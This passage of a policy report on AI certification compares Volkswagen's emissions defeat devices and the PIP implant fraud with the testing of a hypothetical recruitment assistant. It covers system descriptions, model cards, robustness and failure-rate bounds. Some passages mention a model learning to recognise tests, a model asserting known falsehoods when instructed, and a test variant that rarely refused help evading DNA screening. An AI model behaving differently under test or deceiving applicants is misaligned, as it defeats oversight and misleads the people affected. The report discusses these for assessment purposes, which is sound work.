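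Two of the three cars tested were Volkswagens. One emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for NOx and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The third car, from another manufacturer, mostly stayed at or below the limit on the same routes. This shows that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road, and it makes it hard to blame the route or the instruments for the Volkswagens' high readings.

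According to ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*, two of the cars were also tested on rollers at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. These were the two Volkswagens, and they passed.

Three cars are a tiny sample, but ICCT (2014) found a similar pattern in pooled data from 15 diesel cars on 97 trips, covering more than 140 hours and 6,400 kilometres of driving. On average, the cars emitted about seven times the Euro 6 limit for NOx, though a few came close to meeting it. The sample was not random. The data on US cars came from the West Virginia measurements, and the data on European cars came from third parties, most of whom had a stake in the new European rules. Even so, a sevenfold average is too large to be explained by the choice of cars.

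None of these measurements showed why the gap existed. A car might emit more on the road, without any cheating, because its exhaust treatment copes badly with hills. US regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year before it admitted that its software recognised the test. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* explains that the software turned the full emissions controls on only during testing, so the cars met the standard in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount in normal driving. The agency's formal notice of 18 September 2015 listed the clues the software used, including the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is tested on rollers.

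### The ban on defeat devices

US and EU law already prohibited such software, known as a defeat device. Since 2007, EU law has defined a defeat device as a design element that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and makes the emissions controls less effective in circumstances a driver can reasonably expect in normal use. There are exceptions, for example to prevent engine damage.

This definition does not mention recognising a test. It would cover a car whose software could not detect a laboratory test but cut back the exhaust treatment in cool weather, if the laboratory was always warm. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice applied the definition to cars whose emission controls worked fully only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius, and it read the exception for engine protection narrowly. A later ICCT report re-examined test data on diesel cars built before on-road testing began and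 set emission thresholds above which a forbidden device was likely, or almost certain, under the Court's definition.

The ban on defeat devices did not stop Volkswagen from using them for years. The authorities tested cars only on the test cycle, where defeat devices are designed to avoid detection.

 The ban started to work only when regulators took their instruments out onto the road.

### On-road testing and the conformity factor

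Since September 2017, new car models in the EU have had to pass a Real Driving Emissions test as well as the laboratory test. The car is driven on public roads with a portable emissions measurement system for 90 to 120 minutes, divided about equally between town, country and motorway. DieselNet's *EU*, a technical reference on emission rules, lists the conditions for a valid trip, including limits on climbing and acceleration. These conditions keep a tester from producing a pass or a failure by driving abnormally.

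The regulator sets the tolerance with a conformity factor, which it multiplies by the laboratory limit to get the highest value allowed on the road. ICCT (2016) calls this factor a "not-to-exceed multiplier". With a limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre and a factor of 2.1, a car may emit up to 168 milligrams per kilometre on the road. The factor has been lowered in stages.

| Stage | Factor for NOx | Highest value on the road | Reason for the allowance |
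|---|---|---|---|
| Euro 6d-TEMP, from September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km | Time for manufacturers to adapt |
| Euro 6d as first planned, for January 2020 | 1.5 | 120 mg/km | Measurement error of 0.5 |
| Euro 6d as applied, from January 2020 | 1.43 | 114.4 mg/km | Measurement error of 0.43 |
| Euro 6e, from September 2023 for new models | 1.10 | 88 mg/km | Measurement error of 0.10 |

The preamble to the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) presents the first factor, 2.1, as a way to let manufacturers adapt gradually. It presents only the second step as the limit plus a margin for the uncertainty of portable measuring equipment. Readers cannot tell from the number alone whether a factor is a concession to industry or an allowance for imprecise instruments, so a certifier who sets a tolerance for an AI system should state which it is.

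Even the measurement margin was generous for a time. The law still allowed 0.43 when the Commission's own science service estimated that 0.32 would be enough in 2020, and 0.23 in 2021. In December 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had no power to introduce the factors without ordinary legislation. The Court of Justice set this ruling aside in 2022 because the cities that had sued lacked standing, which left open whether the Commission had that power. The recruitment firm faces no dispute over who may set its tolerance, since under internal control it sets its own.

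In the on-road test, the car has to stay below the limit over the whole trip and separately over the urban part, where most people breathe the exhaust, so good results on the motorway cannot hide bad ones in town. Averaging the recruitment assistant's results over CV formats hides the bad ones in the same way, and a separate limit for the format or group that matters most would prevent this.

The other feature is the declared value, a maximum that the manufacturer may set below the legal limit. It appears on the certificate of conformity that the buyer receives. Authorities then test cars in use, for up to five years or 100,000 kilometres. If the cars exceed the declared value by more than the measurement margin, the manufacturer has to take corrective action, even if the cars meet the legal limit.

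DieselNet credits the on-road test with forcing better exhaust treatment and greatly improving compliance under most operating conditions. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses market surveillance data since 2016 and calls the test a "game-changer" for NOx. The Centre is the science service of the Commission, which wrote the rules, and the fines and publicity from the Volkswagen affair must also have had some effect. But emissions on the road did fall for cars that had to pass the test. The certificate still does not cover driving outside the permitted conditions, such as in extreme cold or at high altitude.

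### The PIP implants

Volkswagen sold the cars that the authorities had approved, but those cars behaved differently under test than on the road. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) instead sold implants that differed from those in the approved file.

EU law put breast implants in the highest risk class for medical devices. PIP therefore needed a notified body to approve its quality system and examine the design of its implants, and it hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. The approved design used a medical silicone gel from the supplier Nusil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen's *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* explains that PIP did this at random, so a woman could find out which gel she had only by having the implant removed. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March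 2010.

TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued the certifier for €40,000 after PIP had become insolvent. She argued that checking the delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the substitution.

In *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), a case referred by the German courts, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body (the certifier) has no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if there is evidence that a device may not comply, the body must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, because its duty to suspend or withdraw certificates would otherwise have no practical effect. The court also held that the notified body's involvement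 serves to protect the end users of devices, but that national law determines whether those users can claim damages from a negligent certifier.

Much then depends on what counts as evidence. The French courts found evidence in PIP's purchasing records, which showed that the company bought no approved gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of these implants. Auditors from the certifier, TÜV Rheinland, acknowledged that they had checked the purchasing department. In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance. It overturned the award of damages because the appeal court had blamed the certifier for implants sold from April 2001, before the fraud began. It sent that part of the case to a court in Lyon.

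In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland says that PIP systematically hid the unapproved gel, that the criminal courts recognised the certifier as a victim of the fraud, and that the certifier's role was to verify procedures, not to test finished products. These points could all be true without excusing the missed records. The statement does not mention that the finding of a breach stood. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write that PIP falsified invoices to make its purchases of medical gel look normal, which would help the certifier's case. But the Cour de cassation relied on a criminal investigation that found no falsification in the records of approved gel. PIP had removed its purchases of unapproved gel from the records, leaving a gap where purchases of approved gel should have been.

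The scope of the certificate also determined who could sue. The appeal court accepted claims from 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others who could not document that they had the certified model, according to the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021). An applicant turned down after an AI assistant ranked her might likewise struggle to prove which version of the assistant was used.

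Substitution is easier with software than with silicone. The recruitment firm could pass an assessment with an expensive model and then switch to a cheap one to save money, and employers and applicants would see no difference on the screen. An auditor could detect this with the same check that would have caught PIP, by comparing the number of CVs the assistant ranked in a year with the developer's bills for the certified model and asking the developer to confirm those bills. *Schmitt* interpreted the old medical devices directive, so it does not directly bind notified bodies under the AI Act, though a court would probably reason similarly about their duty to withdraw certificates. The recruitment assistant is assessed under internal control and has no notified body, so nobody outside the firm has this duty of vigilance until a market surveillance authority gets involved.

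### How far the analogy holds

A few test points are enough to certify a scale because engineers understand the physics. They know that load and temperature affect the reading, and that the error changes smoothly between tested loads. A pass at 2 and 5 kilograms is therefore good evidence about 3 kilograms. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models. Chen and Xiao's models often compared CVs differently when only the presentation changed, and some formats disrupted the comparisons far more than others. A certifier who has tested bullet points and paragraphs knows very little about how a model will handle tables. The remedy is to draw test cases from the inputs the system will receive and make a statistical claim about those inputs.

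The list of relevant conditions is also open-ended. A few quantities, such as temperature, altitude, speed and acceleration, define a valid road trip. A list for CVs could start with language, length, layout and occupation, but no one could be sure it was complete. Certifying for declared conditions still works, provided that the certificate lists what it includes and treats everything else as untested. Ordinary software can enforce some of the limits by rejecting CVs in Polish or files without readable text before they reach the model, much as a car can stop when it reaches the edge of its domain. No program can reliably reject CVs that applicants have polished with AI, so the certificate and the tests have to cover them.

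Copies of a model are identical, unlike scales, so nobody has to check each one for manufacturing faults. But a provider can replace every copy overnight. For this reason, the evaluated configuration used in Common Criteria carries over well to models, although a certificate tied to an exact version may lapse at the next update. Medical device regulators partly avoid this problem by approving some planned changes in advance.

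Numerical tolerances carry over to AI models only where there is something to measure. A gas analyser measures NOx, and engineers can estimate how far it is likely to be wrong, so the margin for measurement error could fall from 0.43 to 0.10. No instrument measures which of two job applicants is better, so Chen and Xiao had to invent candidates and make one stronger by design. A tolerance on a requirement such as "picks the best candidate" would therefore only lower the pass mark. But testers can measure how much a score changes when only the name on the CV changes, and a certificate can set a limit on that change.

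Regulators certify driverless cars and operating systems even though these, like language models, lack a simple theory and a short list of conditions, but those certificates guarantee less. Certification of automated driving relies on a qualitative comparison with a human driver, and a Common Criteria certificate states what the laboratory examined but gives no failure rate. A certifier of language models can do somewhat better than either because tests are quick. Running ten thousand CVs through the assistant might take a night, while a single valid road trip takes at least an hour and a half.

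Independent testing in real use is the practice most worth copying, but it is also the one that the recruitment assistant's provider can most easily prevent. The West Virginia engineers needed a car, some analysers and a public road, but not Volkswagen's permission. A researcher who wants to test the assistant needs an account, which the provider can refuse, and real job applications, which only employers hold. Unless the law or the certification scheme guarantees access to both, the assistant will be tested only in artificial conditions.

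The ban on defeat devices needs more adaptation. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to recognise the test, and EU law defines a defeat device as an "element of design". A language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone designing it to, so a ban on deliberate design could miss it. A limit on the gap between results in tests and in normal use would apply whether or not the behaviour was designed.

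## Describing the system and its conditions of use: what model cards supply

A certificate that holds only for declared conditions requires a written record of those conditions and an exact description of the system. Someone new to the system should be able to use this record to set up the same system and decide whether a given use falls within the conditions. Some of this information already exists in model cards and system cards, in which developers publish the uses, test results and limits of a model or a whole system. But a developer's card describes a model that many products will use, so an assessor has to work out which parts apply to a particular product.

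### A description of the recruitment assistant

The firm's description might look like this, with invented details.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | The developer's snapshot of 1 October 2026, with no automatic upgrade and no substitute model |
| Instructions and settings | Instruction file 17, identified by a checksum (a code that changes if anyone edits the file); reasoning on; no memory between applications |
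| Other software | CV text extractor 2.3 and recruiter screen 4.2; no web access or other tools |
| What the employer may change | The vacancy text and up to six selection criteria |
| Permitted task | Scoring and ranking outside applicants for one office vacancy at a time |
| Users | Recruiters who have completed the firm's training |
| Language | Vacancies and CVs in English, including English by non-native writers |
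| Excluded uses | Automatic rejection; decisions on promotion or dismissal; CVs in other languages; scans without readable text |
| Human oversight | Before rejecting anyone, a recruiter reads the top 30 applications and a random tenth of the rest, and records every change to the ranking |
| Not tested | Two-column CVs; vacancies with more than 500 applicants; descriptions of the employer's culture in the vacancy text |

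The weak point is the vacancy text, which the model reads along with the firm's instructions. The firm can freeze its instructions, but each employer writes its own vacancies. An assessor should not let "descriptions of the employer's culture" go untested, because the 2025 experiments on realistic hiring prompts found race and gender gaps after researchers added details of this kind. The firm could test a range of such descriptions, or remove them before the vacancy text reaches the model.

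A provider can turn a bad test result into an excluded use only if somebody can keep those cases out, as with CVs in Polish. Applicants will send two-column CVs even if those are excluded, so a firm that gets poor results on them has to fix the problem or disclose it.

The oversight entry lists actions that an auditor can check in the records. "A human remains in control" would be useless because nobody could say what would breach it. The random tenth is included because a recruiter who reads only from the top will notice a weak applicant the assistant ranked third, but will never see a strong one ranked two hundredth. The sample won't catch every such applicant, but it should reveal a pattern.

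Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that standards could require something close to the last row. Providers would publish which functions the evaluation covered, which interactions nobody has tested yet, and a schedule for extending the coverage. The schedule is a good idea because without one, two-column CVs could remain untested for years.

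### From model cards to system cards

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. The card would state the model's intended uses and users, as well as out-of-scope uses. It would also list the relevant factors, such as groups of people, types of camera or lighting, and break down the test results by each factor and by combinations of them. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs, with separate error rates for combinations of age and gender.

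That format suits a model with a single task, such as a smile detector, which has a fairly short list of relevant factors. But a general-purpose model might rank applicants in one product and debug code in another, and its developers cannot break down results for uses they do not know about.

Many developers also leave their cards incomplete. In 2024 Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that developers filled in the section on training far more often than those on evaluation and limitations. The largest companies, by contrast, publish system cards that can exceed 200 pages, and an assessor has to work out which configuration each number describes.

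### The configuration behind the numbers

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers two products built on the same model. Fable is for general use, and Mythos is for vetted customers and has looser safeguards in fields such as biology. For its tests of harmful requests, Anthropic used the final snapshot of the model without the extra safeguards it applies to customers' traffic. It ran most of these tests in two settings. One was the API, the interface that other firms' software uses, with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation). The other was Anthropic's own chat service, claude.ai, with a "near-final" system prompt.

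This account is clear by industry standards, but neither setting is quite what customers received. Before launch, Anthropic changed the claude.ai prompt to correct weaknesses in conversations about self-harm, and it added the safeguards at launch. A firm that rents the model writes its own instructions, which creates a third setting that Anthropic did not test.

The product's name does not reliably identify the configuration tested. In the election integrity results, the row for Mythos 5.1 includes a claude.ai score that Anthropic obtained with Fable 5.1, as a note under the table explains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, first appeared on 9 June. Two days later the company corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and changed the effort setting at which it said Fable had done best on one test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)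 also has a change log. An assessor who cites a card should therefore give the version's date and keep a copy.

When one of Fable 5.1's safeguards blocks a request, Anthropic's products can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to answer instead. Anthropic included this fallback in its tests of prompt injection, which are attempts to take over the model with hidden text. If the recruitment assistant had such a fallback, different models might score two applicants for the same job, so the description above rules out substitutes.

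SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) shows how much can change between the tested version of a model and the released one. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, received access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, three weeks before its release. It tested several variants with the same underlying model but different safeguards. One benchmark consisted of requests for help evading the screening of DNA orders. The first variant refused 2.1% of these requests with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

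All the variants with full production safeguards refused every request, so a test of the finished product alone would have missed the weakness. The weakness still mattered because a user might get around the filters, and OpenAI might switch them off for trusted customers. A certificate based on the first variant would have described a system that OpenAI replaced before launch. The assessor needs results for the version on sale and a separate test of each safeguard the certificate relies on.

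### How far results move between settings

Because Anthropic used the same underlying model in both settings, comparing them is in effect an experiment on system instructions. The table gives some of the results for Fable 5.1, with Anthropic's margins of error in percentage points.

| Test | API, no instructions | claude.ai instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless answers to single harmful requests | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
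| Refusals of acceptable requests | 0% | 0.34% (± 0.06) |
| Appropriate throughout conversations on child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Appropriate throughout conversations on suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |
| Appropriate throughout conversations on elections | 90% (± 5) | 88% (± 6) |

The single requests covered 16 policy areas. For the conversations, Anthropic's experts wrote a user's persona, aims and tactics, and another Claude model played that user. Graders used different criteria for each subject, so the conversation figures can be compared across each row but not down the column.

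The claude.ai instructions reduced the share of harmful answers to single requests from 5.33% to 0.47%. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the failing answers discouraged drug use but included too much practical detail. The 5.33% figure therefore overstates how often the model did something dangerous, though the comparison between settings is still informative. The instructions also made the model refuse a few more acceptable requests, and they produced no measurable improvement in conversations about elections.

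The models' ranking also changed. Without instructions, Fable 5.1 had the lowest rate of harmless answers among the five Claude models that Anthropic compared, but on claude.ai its rate was within 0.01 points of the highest. A firm that chose a model from the results without instructions might reject one that would do very well inside its product.

The effect of language is harder to judge from the card. Anthropic tested single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and the overall rates combine all seven. Anthropic notes elsewhere that the quality of Claude's output varies by language. If each language had an equal share of the requests, a rate of 97% in six languages and 81% in the seventh would give almost exactly the total in the table. An assessor who cares about one of these languages has to ask for its figures, and one who cares about Polish,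 which was not tested, would have to run the test.

The test closest to recruitment is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering. Some of its questions don't include enough information to answer. In one, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet at a book club, and the model has to say who was forgetful. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and Mythos 5.1 got 100% of such questions right. When the text did contain the answer, the model was right 89.9% of the time, and its errors leaned little towards or away from stereotypes.

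Anthropic ran this benchmark without a system prompt, although the earlier hiring experiments found that bias can appear when the instructions become realistic. The benchmark also allows a model to decline to guess which of two people was forgetful, whereas the recruitment assistant must score every applicant. The result would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant treats age groups alike.

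OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections on users under 18 and on agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. Separate results are useful because the surrounding software can cause failures of its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's next system card, in which teams using the model for scientific tasks reported significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these to particular products and tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability. In the recruitment assistant, the text extractor might read straight across a two-column CV and mix up two jobs. The applicant would then get a low score even if the model assessed the garbled text sensibly.

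Changes much smaller than a whole system prompt also affect a model's behaviour, as the earlier experiments with reformatted CVs and added requests for a rationale showed. An assessor therefore can't assume that a light edit to the instructions is harmless.

### Robustness of what, and to what

Article 15 of the AI Act requires robustness without defining it. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) report in *Lost in Vagueness* that the only international document on robustness that Europe's standards bodies had adopted describes it as maintaining performance under any circumstances. Nobody could certify that a system does this. They argue that a claim of robustness has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what").

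SecureBio's results show why the first part is necessary. Four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards all scored between about 59% and 62% on the virology knowledge questions they answered, but refusals on the screening benchmark ranged from none to all across the variants SecureBio tested.

Under the oversight rule above, the recruitment assistant's most important result is who makes the top 30, so the score may be the wrong thing to keep stable. If a new layout lowers every applicant's score by three points, the ranking stays the same and nobody is worse off. If it lowers only one applicant's score by half a point, she may drop from 30th to 31st, and the recruiter may never read her application.

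The choice also depends on which errors do most harm. In Tamponi and colleagues' example, a video filter for children should let through very little harmful material, even if it also blocks many acceptable videos. A shoplifting detector may reasonably do the opposite and accept false alarms so that it misses few thieves. The recruitment assistant seems closer to the detector, because a recruiter can quickly discard a weak applicant ranked near the top but will probably never find a strong one ranked near the bottom.

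Tamponi and colleagues look at the use case, the data and the model to decide what the system should be robust to. In hiring, the system may encounter hidden instructions in CVs and employers with unusual criteria. The data are text, so testers can alter characters, words or whole sentences to imitate typing errors, synonyms or a change of style. The model also has its own sensitivities, which vary with its design and training method. Testers first measure performance under standard conditions, then introduce the changes and compare the results with a limit they have set for that use.

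A language model may give the same CV a different score on a second run. Bisconti and Galisai therefore define reproducibility as the stability of measured properties, not as identical output. Testers would fix the software versions and the source of randomness for a baseline, then vary the conditions to reflect real use and report how much the results differ between runs and between computers. For the assistant, this means scoring unchanged CVs several times before testing any new layout. Otherwise, testers could mistake ordinary variation in the scores for an effect of the layout.

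A usable requirement might then be that an applicant who makes the top 30 with a bullet-point CV also makes it when the same facts appear in paragraphs or AI-polished prose. It would still need a permitted rate of exceptions.

### General or sector-specific standards

Tamponi and colleagues then argue that general standards cannot settle these choices, because the right test depends on the use. They compare two studies of medical image recognition. In the first, researchers trained a model to detect kidney cancer in tissue slides and attacked it with six kinds of deliberately altered image. In the second, researchers trained a model to find signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both studies used the same broad type of neural network and measured how well the model separated sick from healthy cases before and after the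 change, but the changes had almost nothing in common.

This comparison shows that robustness tests differ in practice. It is weaker evidence that they should differ, because the two teams may have had different research interests. A hospital would want the cancer detector to work on slides from another laboratory, and it might want the tuberculosis detector to resist tampering. The example also complicates setting standards by sector, since both systems belong to medical imaging and a standard for that sector would still have to specify which tests apply to which use.

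With general standards, laboratories can reuse their tools and staff, buyers can compare products, and committees have fewer documents to update. The last advantage matters because even the general AI standards are late. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the Commission's Joint Research Centre wants a small number of general requirements, with sector provisions only where strictly necessary. The Commission is more open to specialisation in its formal request to the standards bodies. It asks for specifications for particular uses where relevant, and otherwise for at least a range of technical options with guidance on how to apply them.

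Tamponi and colleagues propose keeping a general layer of standards for shared terms and principles, and adding standards for each domain that list the likely disturbances and how to test for them. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of tests and benchmarks, to which providers could propose additions. The repository would be quicker to update than a standard, but providers' contributions would be only informative and carry no presumption of conformity. Providers would have a reason to propose tests that their own products pass, so somebody would have to screen the proposals.

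Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define the methods and the form of the evidence, while a profile for each use sets the thresholds. They point out that a rate of missed cases that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. The same test of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy can be used in a clinic and on a railway, with different pass marks. One risk is that the sector authority and the digital technology authority each assume that the other is checking.

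This division seems right for the recruitment assistant. A general standard could specify how to vary an input, how many times to repeat a run and what to report. A recruitment profile might need only a few pages, listing the changes of layout, name, language and employer's text that every product must be tested on, and the largest acceptable change in whose applications get read. Until such a profile exists, the firm's description can serve the same purpose for a single product, though with limits that the firm sets for itself.

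### What an assessor may take from a card

A card is good evidence of which model the developer released, which uses the developer prohibits and how it tested the model. It is also good evidence of the weaknesses it reports, because a developer has little reason to invent them. Anthropic reports, for instance, that when Mythos 5.1 judges the harm to be low, it follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than recent Claude models do. An assessor could test for this by checking whether the recruitment assistant gives applicants a false reason for a low score when the vacancy text asks for one.

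Favourable results deserve more caution. Anthropic ran most of its tests in-house, and even a perfectly measured harmless-answer rate from claude.ai is weak evidence of how a product with other instructions will behave. The assessor needs new results from the firm's own configuration, broken down by the groups, layouts and kinds of vacancy that the description covers. Bisconti and Galisai suggest that standards could require providers to supply a ready-made test environment, which would let the assessor repeat the firm's tests without rebuilding the whole system.

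The assessor also needs to check the model's identity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, ten weeks after the date on the card for version 5.1, so a firm could easily attach the 5.1 card to a 5.2 model. The firm's logs should record which model produced each score, so that the assessor can check them against the description.

The developer's card can't cover software that the firm built itself. The assessor can check the text extractor by comparing a hundred CVs with the text that reached the model and looking for missing lines. This takes an afternoon and may explain some low scores that would otherwise look like the model's mistakes.

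## Turning test results into a claim with a stated failure rate

Once the firm behind the recruitment assistant has described the system and its conditions of use, it can test the assistant under those conditions and report how often it fails. This failure rate depends on both the assistant and the mix of applications in the test.

Suppose the firm counts a failure whenever an applicant who belongs in the top 30 drops out of it when the assistant scores the CV she actually sent. With plain CVs this happens 1% of the time, because scores vary a little between runs. It happens 4% of the time with CVs that applicants have polished with AI, and 20% of the time with two-column CVs, which the text extractor garbles. (All these figures are invented.) The overall failure rate F is the sum, over all contexts, of each context's share of use (q) times its failure rate (p):

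F = q₁p₁ + q₂p₂ + q₃p₃ + …

Two employers buy the assistant. Most applicants to the bank send plain CVs, while many applicants to the design agency like two columns.

| Context | Failure rate | Share at the bank | Adds to the bank's rate | Share at the agency | Adds to the agency's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVs | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 50% | 0.5% |
| AI-polished CVs | 4% | 15% | 0.6% | 30% | 1.2% |
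| Two-column CVs | 20% | 5% | 1.0% | 20% | 4.0% |
| All CVs | | 100% | 2.4% | 100% | 5.7% |

If the requirement is a failure rate below 5%, the same assistant passes at the bank and fails at the agency. A certificate that gives only the bank's 2.4% would mislead the agency. If it also gives the rate for each of the three contexts, any employer can put its own shares into the formula, so a certifier should normally ask for those rates. If each context had its own 5% limit, as town driving has its own limit in the emissions test, the assistant would fail everywhere until the firm repaired its text extractor.

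### From a count of failures to an upper bound

A test measures the true rate only roughly. An assistant that fails on 8 of 400 cases has an observed rate of 2%, but one with a true rate of 3% would do that well about 15% of the time. A careful claim therefore uses an upper bound, which *Available Guardrails* (2026) describes as the largest error rate consistent with the errors observed. The standard method dates from 1934. The tester assumes a true rate p and calculates the chance of seeing k or fewer failures in n cases:

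P(k or fewer) = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from 0 to k

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n cases fail. The tester then raises p until this chance falls to 5%. That value of p is the upper bound at 95% confidence.

With no failures, the formula simplifies to (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. For 300 clean cases, p is 0.99%, which supports the claim "below 1%". Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that "below 1 in 1,000" requires 2,995 clean cases and "below 1 in 10,000" requires 29,956. The rule of three, an approximation from 1983, estimates p as 3 divided by the number of clean cases.

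The firm can still support the claim if a case fails, but it needs a longer test. To support "below 1%", it needs 473 cases if one of them fails and 628 if two do. It also has to fix the number of cases in advance. A firm that kept adding cases until the bound fell below 1% would succeed too often, and the stated confidence would be false.

At 95% confidence, an assistant whose true failure rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The probability that a certified assistant is acceptable need not be 95%, because it also depends on how many unacceptable assistants apply. If every applicant were unacceptable, every certificate issued would be wrong.

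The reader also needs to know whether the bound is one-sided. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided interval, which splits the permitted error between a lower and an upper bound. For the same 300 clean cases, its formula gives an upper bound of 1.2% at 95% confidence, which is too high to support the claim "below 1%".

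This assumes that the tester draws the cases at random from the use the claim covers. The US standards agency NIST separates benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. As the trade publication Executive Gov explains, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for the wider population of similar questions. If the firm always tests with the same 400 CVs, it can report exactly how the assistant did on them, but a claim about future applicants needs a sample that represents those applicants.

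The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for signing in without passwords, already states error rates this way when it certifies fingerprint and face recognition. At the strictest level of its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a device must wrongly accept fewer than 1 in 10,000 strangers and wrongly reject fewer than 5% of its owners' attempts. Both limits apply to the upper end of an 80% confidence interval, a looser standard than a 95% interval.

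The laboratory needs at least 245 test subjects at this level. So few can be enough for a rate of 1 in 10,000 because 245 subjects form 29,890 pairs, close to Kaur's 29,956 clean cases. Pairs that share a person are not independent, so the laboratory estimates the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling its data. A tester of the recruitment assistant could also reuse CVs in many combinations, provided the statistics account for the reuse.

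### The risk of failing an acceptable system

ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) calls the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A certifier who considers only the consumer's risk may set a test that hardly any acceptable product can pass. Suppose the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%, and an assistant passes only if it has no failures in 300 cases. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 22% of the time.

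Allowing some failures in a larger sample reduces this risk. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) includes a test with a 5% limit on the failure rate, 400 cases and a 97.5% confidence level. It permits at most 11 failures, or an observed rate of 2.75%. The table gives the chance of passing this test and the chance of passing a version with 1,600 cases. The middle two rows come from the paper, and the others apply the same rule to the assistant at the bank and the agency.

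| True failure rate | Chance of passing with 400 cases | Chance of passing with 1,600 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4% (the bank) | 74% | Over 99% |
| 3.3% | 33% | 91% |
| 4.6% | 4% | 9% |
| 5.7% (the agency) | 0.4% | Under 1% |

The first three systems are all within the limit. With 400 cases, the assistant at the bank would fail about one time in four by chance. With 1,600, it would almost always pass, while the agency's version would still almost always fail. Running 1,200 more CVs costs little, so the firm should pay for the larger test. A system very close to the limit would fail either test most of the time.

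Before the test, a firm can work out its chance of passing by putting its best estimate of the true rate into the binomial formula. *Available Guardrails* calls this chance the certificate's availability. The FIDO Alliance says makers of biometric devices probably aim for error rates well below the required ones so as not to fail by chance. A demanding test of a 5% limit therefore pushes firms towards a true rate nearer 2%. This benefits applicants, though the firm may spend money on improvements the stated limit didn't require.

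The mathematics doesn't require a 95% level. Kaur would base the strength of evidence required on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and a regulator starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a clean test should shift the odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% then takes 915 clean cases. Distinguishing 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 20,000 takes 92,097. Someone still has to judge how bad an unfair rejection is, but this method at least makes that judgement explicit.

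### The conformance claim

Besides a failure rate, a context mix and a confidence level, a complete claim must state which version of the system it covers and when it stops being true. deVadoss's definition of a conformance claim includes both. For the bank's recruitment assistant, the claim might look like this.

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Frozen configuration | The model snapshot, instructions, tools and settings in the firm's description, identified by a checksum |
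| Declared context mix | 80% plain CVs, 15% AI-polished, 5% two-column |
| Failure threshold | Below 5% |
| Confidence level | 97.5%, from 1,600 fresh cases |
| Expiry | After 50,000 applications |
| Fallback | Recruiters read every application themselves |

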